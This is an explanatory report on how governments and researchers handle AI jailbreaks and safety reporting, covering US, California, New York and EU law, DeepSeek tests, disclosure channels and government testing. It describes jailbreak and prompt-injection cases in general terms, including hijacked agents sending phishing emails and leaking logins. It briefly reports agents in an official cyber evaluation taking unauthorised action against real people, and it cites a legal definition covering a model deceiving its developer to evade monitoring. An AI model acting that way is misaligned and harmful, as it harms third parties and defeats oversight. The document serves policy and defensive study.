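Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report on their red teaming. This requirement applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously help with tasks such as making weapons or attacking computers. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any model then on the market had used. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower.

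Developers had to tell the government about:

- their training plans and the security around them;
- who held the model's weights and how they protected them;
- the results of red teaming, and what they had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on how to test. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. As written, this interim duty did not require developers to run tests, fix jailbreaks, or pass on jailbreaks that outsiders had reported.

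The order counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added protections to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities, so a company could not avoid the reporting duty by training its model to refuse. The order also listed the "removal of safeguards" as a risk of publishing weights and called for a report on the subject. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded that the evidence about the added risk was not enough to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the most capable open models and keep the option of restricting them later.

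Neither the DEF CON results nor the study by Zou and colleagues appears in the order as a reason for the reporting duty. Both probably helped make red teaming familiar in Washington, but the companies had already agreed to it in July, and the order largely turned that promise into a reporting requirement.

The requirement did not last long enough to show whether it worked. Commerce began with a mandatory survey of companies that it believed were building such models, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed permanent quarterly reporting. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the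 White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He revoked dozens of other Biden orders at the same time and objected to this one as a burden on innovation, so the revocation is little evidence of whether red-team reports were valuable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the revoked order's tasks returned in a 2026 order.

### California's SB 1047

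California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 by making developers responsible for preventing disasters. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. The bill targeted "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

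Safeguard failures entered the argument mainly through open-weight models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version of the bill that treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after someone had retrained the model. A developer who wanted to publish weights therefore had to consider how others might modify the model. In the final version, a person who spent less than $10 million retraining a model took on no duties under the bill. The original developer was therefore responsible for taking reasonable care over cheaper modifications, including the removal of refusals, which costs far less than $10 million.

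Opponents argued that no developer could give such assurances and that the bill would end the release of open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill's "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, would deter other developers from building on open models because they would worry that programs they had downloaded could be deleted. Legislators had already narrowed that requirement to copies under the original developer's control. This protected people who had downloaded a copy, but it also exempted copies that nobody could recall, the kind that had worried Blumenthal and Hawley the year before.

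The final version of California's *SB 1047* would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, protect their weights from theft and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted plan. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and employees who raised concerns would have had legal protection.

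SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, once harm had occurred, the fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for a later violation could reach 30%. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe,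 but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not mention jailbreaks or open weights.

His point about size soon looked stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled some of the best American ones. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but the true cost of training was probably still well below SB 1047's threshold.

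### Two tests of DeepSeek

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Cisco published a jailbreak test it had run on the model with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They chose 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and used an automated attack. According to Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), R1 blocked none of them.

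| Model | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% |

Many headlines mentioned only R1's 100% failure rate. But R1 and Meta's model differed by just two answers out of 50, too few to rank one below the other. GPT-4o, which millions of people were using, also failed most of the time. The test gave good evidence that R1's safeguards were poor, but much weaker evidence that Chinese models were unusual in this respect. Like Zou's study, it measured whether a model complied, not what the attacker gained.

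The government's own test came eight months later. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

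CAISI also gave AI agents ordinary tasks and attacked them with prompt injection, a test more relevant to an office that might adopt the model. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Either the American models had improved a great deal since Cisco's test, or CAISI used a weaker jailbreak. The two sets of rates don't show which, because the testers used different requests and attacks. CAISI was also following a White House plan that required it to examine Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. This is a reason to want another organization to repeat the test, though Cisco had found the same weakness in R1 without any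 such requirement.

### Why governments banned DeepSeek

Most of the early bans came too soon for CAISI's results to have influenced them, and some came too soon for Cisco's. Governments gave other reasons:

- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, the day before Cisco published, because the company had not properly explained what it collected.
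- Texas banned the app from state devices on 31 January, together with several other Chinese apps. Governor Greg Abbott accused them of harvesting data for the Chinese Communist Party.
- Taiwan told government agencies to stop using DeepSeek at the same time, citing the risk that information would leak to China.
- Australia removed it from federal government systems on 4 February. Officials were concerned about how much data it collected and about foreign authorities' power to demand that data.
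- New York banned it from state devices on 10 February, when Governor Kathy Hochul cited foreign surveillance, censorship and the theft of data.

A security finding about data did feature in the debate in Congress. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found hidden code on DeepSeek's login page that could send user information to China Mobile, a state-owned firm that American regulators had barred from the US market. The Associated Press reported this on 5 February after outside experts checked the code at its request and confirmed the link, though nobody saw data reach China Mobile during test logins from North America. The next day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood announced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices, and Gottheimer cited the discovery. The two men had opposed Chinese control of TikTok for years, so they might well have proposed the ban anyway, but the finding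 gave them a specific reason to act that week.

The rules were still based on Chinese ownership after CAISI had published. In December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. It defined the banned models by who had made them, so a Chinese model's safeguards, however good, would not have counted in its favor.

Blocking an app on official devices is a sensible way to protect data, because it stops officials from typing government information into a service in China. It would be a poor response to a jailbreak, because someone who wants help with a crime can use a personal phone or download the weights, and officials doing ordinary work gain little from a model that refuses criminal requests. Of all the test results, CAISI's finding about hijacked agents would have been the best argument for keeping DeepSeek out of government offices, and it would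 apply even to a copy running on American servers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a framework for California, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their work. A later California State Assembly analysis described the bill as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. The bill set no minimum standard for companies' safeguards. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

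The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they check that the safeguards work. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Newsom's objection about smaller models in his veto message could also be raised against these thresholds.

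SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The academics had also recommended a safe harbor for outside researchers, but the law does not contain one.

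New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. Their changes, passed in 2026, removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial danger to public safety.

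California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for the developers the law covers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day.

The rewriting also changed which failures a company has to report. Under SB 1047, a reportable incident was one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the list of examples included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". The RAISE Act originally used nearly the same wording. SB 53 instead requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

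1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

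New York's amended Act closely follows this definition.

| Bill or law | Time to report | Would a company have to report a serious jailbreak that had harmed no one? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 72 hours | Probably, if it clearly raised the risk of a critical harm |
| RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | 72 hours | Probably, on the same condition |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
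| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | 72 hours | No |

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that makes a frontier model give detailed help with a biological weapon, and tells only the developer. Under SB 1047 or the first New York bill, the company's lawyers would have had to consider whether this was a critical failure of controls, and would have found it hard to argue that it wasn't. Under SB 53, they can conclude that the jailbreak doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody has taken the weights or suffered harm, the developer has not lost control of the model, and the user, not the model, used deception.

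The jailbreak could still cause legal trouble in other ways. The company could be in violation if it ignores a report of the jailbreak after promising a certain response in its published framework, or if it makes a misleading public statement about how well its safeguards work. Both depend on what the company chose to publish, so a cautious company can avoid much of the risk by promising less.

There are good reasons not to require a report of every jailbreak. Testers find them constantly, most are minor, and a state office that received thousands would struggle to pick out the dangerous ones. The earlier wording would have required a report only when a failure had clearly increased the risk of a disaster. Judging that is harder than counting injuries, but it would have warned officials while there was still time to act. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from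 the public, but only of critical safety incidents, so the researcher in this example would have no clear way to report the problem there either.

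## Reporting channels and legal protection for people who find AI flaws, since 2024

California's and New York's laws do not require companies to report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, so officials often learn of one only if the finder chooses to tell them. Finders usually have to break a company's terms of service to test its model, and many companies give them nowhere to send the results. Since 2024, researchers have campaigned for legal protection and a shared way to report flaws, with partial success. Government testers get much better access, but only at companies that agree to give it.

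### From finding to publication

Software security has an established routine for handling flaws. The finder reproduces the flaw and tells the developer, someone warns other developers whose products share it, the developers release a fix, and the finder publishes the details. People who find jailbreaks try to follow the same routine but have difficulty at every step.

A tester looking for flaws has to get the model to produce something its developer forbids. From the outside, this looks much like misuse, so the developer may close the account before the tester has finished.

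To reproduce a jailbreak, an engineer needs to know which system the finder attacked. People can use Claude, for example, on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product, and in several versions and modes. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. An engineer working from such a report may test the wrong version.

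Many people who find AI flaws can't reach an engineer. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Some of the largest developers have a channel but exclude jailbreaks from it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave listed Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among them. Google's users could press a thumbs-down button or file a legal complaint, but neither option let them describe a method of attack.

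In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the email address that xAI gave for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have read the report and acted on it without telling him, but someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing can't know whether to wait, try someone else or go public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason.

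OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each company decides who may take part, grades submissions against unpublished criteria and requires a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The agreements protect the public from premature leaks, but they can also spare the company embarrassment long after the danger has passed. Anthropic dropped the non-disclosure requirement in a separate, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

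When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the agreements may also prevent a participant in one company's bounty from warning the others. Companies that receive reports don't normally forward them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members to share such information, but outsiders can't see how much they share.

Even people with good contacts at AI companies have little control over whether or when the flaws they report are fixed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act. In ordinary software security, the finder's plan to publish after a few months gives the company a deadline. Bounty participants bound to permanent silence can't set one. Many other people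 who find jailbreaks post them on social media, where criminals can read them before the developer has responded.

### The case for a safe harbor

In March 2024, 23 researchers proposed that AI companies protect people who test their released products in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Terms of service commonly banned jailbreaking and similar tests, and allowed the company to close an account without giving a reason. Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could not rely on the safe harbor in a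 dispute with the company.

The researchers knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but described one case in full. After the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, which cost him hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

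This is good evidence that companies suspended researchers, but it doesn't establish how often. Southen was one of the paper's authors, and the rest of the evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. They also said their sample left out anyone the rules had deterred from testing at all, so the discussions could have understated the problem. Researchers who did run tests tended to pick milder subjects or use models such as Llama 2, which they could run on their own machines without risking an account suspension. As a result, some of the most widely used products got less scrutiny than they otherwise would have.

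The proposal combined a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks, and waive any of its own terms that forbade the research. Under the technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would reinstate suspended accounts after a fair appeal. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue them could still suspend their accounts.

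The protection proposed by Longpre and colleagues would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, so criminals could not qualify just by claiming to be researchers. Researchers would have to obey the law, avoid harming users, promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would fail these conditions and could still be sued.

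That answer works for lawsuits but is less convincing for accounts, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide immediately, without waiting for evidence as a court can, and it can't take back an answer. The researchers suggested that universities or non-profits approve people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approved. Meta already shared social media data with researchers through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Advance approval would make the company's decision easier but do little for capable hobbyists who don't belong to an institution.

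A company also can't waive criminal law. Generating some kinds of images is illegal for any purpose, so people who test image models would need protection from governments too. The proposal wouldn't have helped employees either, such as the three safety researchers whom, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although the wording left some doubt about which tests it covered. Other companies moved more slowly. More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned researchers that safe harbors might not apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their security programmes.

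### The copyright exemption that regulators refused

Researchers also asked the US government to protect "trustworthiness" research on generative AI in the 2024 round of exemptions from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing software locks. The requested exemption would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, which the existing exemption for security research did not clearly include. The researchers argued that the Act deterred them because their work could involve getting past safeguards such as account login systems.

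According to the Federal Register notice (2024), opponents replied that the proposed wording was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players, that the researchers had not explained which locks they needed to bypass, and that the technology was too new for such a rule. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption. It thought that the Act did not apply to most of the research, but that certain prompts might count as bypassing a lock. It also believed the academics who described being deterred.

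The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register had found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, stressed that the Office was not judging the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

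The Copyright Office gave researchers some of what they wanted by concluding that three common practices do not, on their own, violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing limits on how fast a user can send requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that researchers threatened with legal action over these practices can cite the Office's view. But an official interpretation is weaker than an exemption, and it does not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking encryption to study something other than security also probably remains illegal.

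The refusal was reasonable on the narrow question. A researcher with a copyright exemption could still lose their account, which is why Longpre and colleagues had asked for a technical safe harbor as well as a legal one. The Librarian urged Congress to take up the wider issue. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on eight services

In early 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon. Kuzsmar's worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on each service, so telling only one company would have left the others exposed.

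The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified seven companies and published vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, on 25 April 2025.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
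| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft, which makes Copilot, has no entry in the list of companies. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but it published only DeepSeek's statement and did not say which services had changed. An official who read the note could not have told which chatbots were still vulnerable.

DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The example it received apparently showed the model revealing its "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. It promised to keep improving its protections.

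DeepSeek's answer is defensible by the usual standards of software security. If nobody obtained secret data or took control of a computer, an engineer might well say that nobody had breached the system. But DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, even though it included DeepSeek among the affected services in the same note. It listed the other six companies as "Unknown", although it included their services too.

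### Why vulnerability databases fit jailbreaks badly

The confusion in the note comes largely from a format designed for ordinary software. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score and lists the affected versions. A company's security staff can then check whether the company uses an affected version and, if so, install the patch.

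Under the CVE programme's definition, a vulnerability has to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, by exposing data, corrupting something or taking the system out of service. A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may do none of these. A prompt injection that leaks a user's emails fits the definition much more easily.

Versions and fixes are also hard to record in a vulnerability database. A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards without changing its name, so an entry can go out of date within days. A fix might reduce a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 3%, but a database that offers only "affected" and "not affected" can't record the difference. Customers of a hosted chatbot also have nothing to install, so they have much less practical reason to look up an entry.

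A jailbreak's severity depends heavily on what the model can do once its safeguards fail. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing or malware. The same jailbreak could become far more dangerous when a company releases a more capable model.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2024 would have required agencies to address the problem. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act in May. It would have required NIST to add AI flaws to its database, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to update the CVE programme, which it sponsors, to cover them too. It would also have created a public database of voluntary reports on AI security and safety incidents. In September, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer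 introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have required NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to its database and study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed.

The House science committee approved the Ross bill that month, but neither bill became law before the session ended in January 2025. Either bill would have forced someone to decide what counts as an AI vulnerability, which might have prevented the confusion over DeepSeek's status a few months later. Both would also have added work to NIST's vulnerability database, which already had a backlog of thousands of ordinary software flaws in 2024. Neither would have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

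### One report for many recipients

When Congress did not act, researchers set out to build a shared reporting system themselves. Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI had called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share the information. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in 2026, is the most developed result of that effort.

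The 12 existing systems that its designers surveyed had little in common. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic already offered. The designers also consulted 49 experts. Those who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a detailed one.

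FLARE-AI first classifies the problem, then shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. The finder can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. FLARE-AI accepts any "flaw", which Longpre and colleagues define broadly enough to include problems that involve no attacker and have not yet harmed anyone. A finder can therefore warn the companies concerned about a jailbreak without first settling whether it is a true vulnerability.

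A finder can also send the report to CERT/CC, whose experts check whether other products share the weakness, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and can issue a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This should warn more companies sooner, but it does not oblige them to answer. Most of the companies in VU#667211 gave no statement for publication, even though a coordinator contacted them directly.

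Easier reporting could also bring companies more trivial reports than they can handle, particularly if each one goes to a dozen recipients. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, advised companies to decide how they would handle AI findings before the volume of submissions forced them to. British officials have warned that companies without suitable processes might mishandle reports of bypassed safeguards, according to Professional Security.

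Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would check who was submitting each report, grade the report against a published standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Companies would receive fewer but better reports. The clearinghouse would also hold working attacks on every major model, which would make it an attractive target for thieves and intelligence services. China's 48-hour rule raised a similar worry about a central store of unpatched flaws.

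Publication is the hardest part of software's disclosure routine to apply to AI. A software researcher can usually publish an exploit after 90 days with limited harm, since most careful users will have installed the patch. A jailbreak may still work occasionally after a fix, and may keep working on other companies' models and on downloaded copies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. This is a sensible compromise, though it would make the results harder for other researchers to check.

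### Government testers

UK AISI and CAISI avoid many of these obstacles because they test with the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. UK AISI has its own arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

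According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers can then measure separately what the model could do for an attacker who had completely defeated its safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to defeat. An outside researcher with an ordinary account can rarely measure these separately. In 2025 OpenAI also gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for monitoring.

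This access has produced findings that the companies had missed. CAISI's researchers found two flaws in an OpenAI agent. The company's engineers at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker, but by combining them with a known method of hijacking agents, the researchers could take over another user's agent about half the time. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak at Anthropic so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success but also admitted serious weaknesses.

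More recent tests suggest that experts can still break the strongest safeguards within a working day. UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked because the system it was given to test was misconfigured, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that UK AISI then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6.

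Six hours of expert work is still an obstacle to most criminals. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, put the time needed to get a model to help with biological misuse at five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Government testers know more about the safeguards than a criminal would, so an outsider would probably need longer.

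Testing powerful agents can itself cause harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

In the US, findings can reach other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across government. Its members can join and comment on evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports, so a finding doesn't have to leave the department to reach officials who can restrict a product. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, so it can brief ministers without publishing anything.

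CAISI's other duties could affect how it uses what it learns. NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it tests American technology for dangers and also protects it from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It may therefore hesitate to publicise a weakness that a foreign regulator could cite.

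Both institutes work through voluntary agreements. They can tell a company that its safeguards have failed and help repair them, but a company that disagrees can release the model anyway unless another authority has the power to stop it.

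## European duties to test and report, and the Grok image case, 2024 to 2026

The British and American institutes test by agreement, but the European Union made testing a legal duty in its AI Act of 2024, which also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Legislators wrote these duties before anyone had found a particular flaw, so when something goes wrong, a regulator can start by checking whether the company did what the law required. But the EU has postponed some of the duties, and its biggest case so far about a failed AI safeguard began under its social media law instead. That case concerns sexualised pictures of real people that the chatbot Grok produced in early 2026.

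### Testing duties in the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring or policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists poisoned training data, breaches of confidentiality and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err, among the possible attacks.

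Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and one applicant hides an instruction to the system in a CV. This is a prompt injection, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act would require the developer to have taken suitable measures against it. The attack could still succeed without the developer having broken the law, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. This standard is realistic, since nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection, but it gives developers little idea of how much protection is enough. The Act leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

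Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under *Article 55*, the developer has to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU;
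- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

President Biden's executive order made companies report the results of any red teaming they had done. Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to do the testing. It sets no pass mark, so a developer that finds a universal jailbreak has to assess and reduce the risk but doesn't automatically have to withhold the model.

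### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

"Without undue delay" doesn't set a specific deadline, so the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets one for each type of harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
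|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has to report a power cut sooner than a death, presumably because damage to infrastructure can keep spreading before officials hear about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

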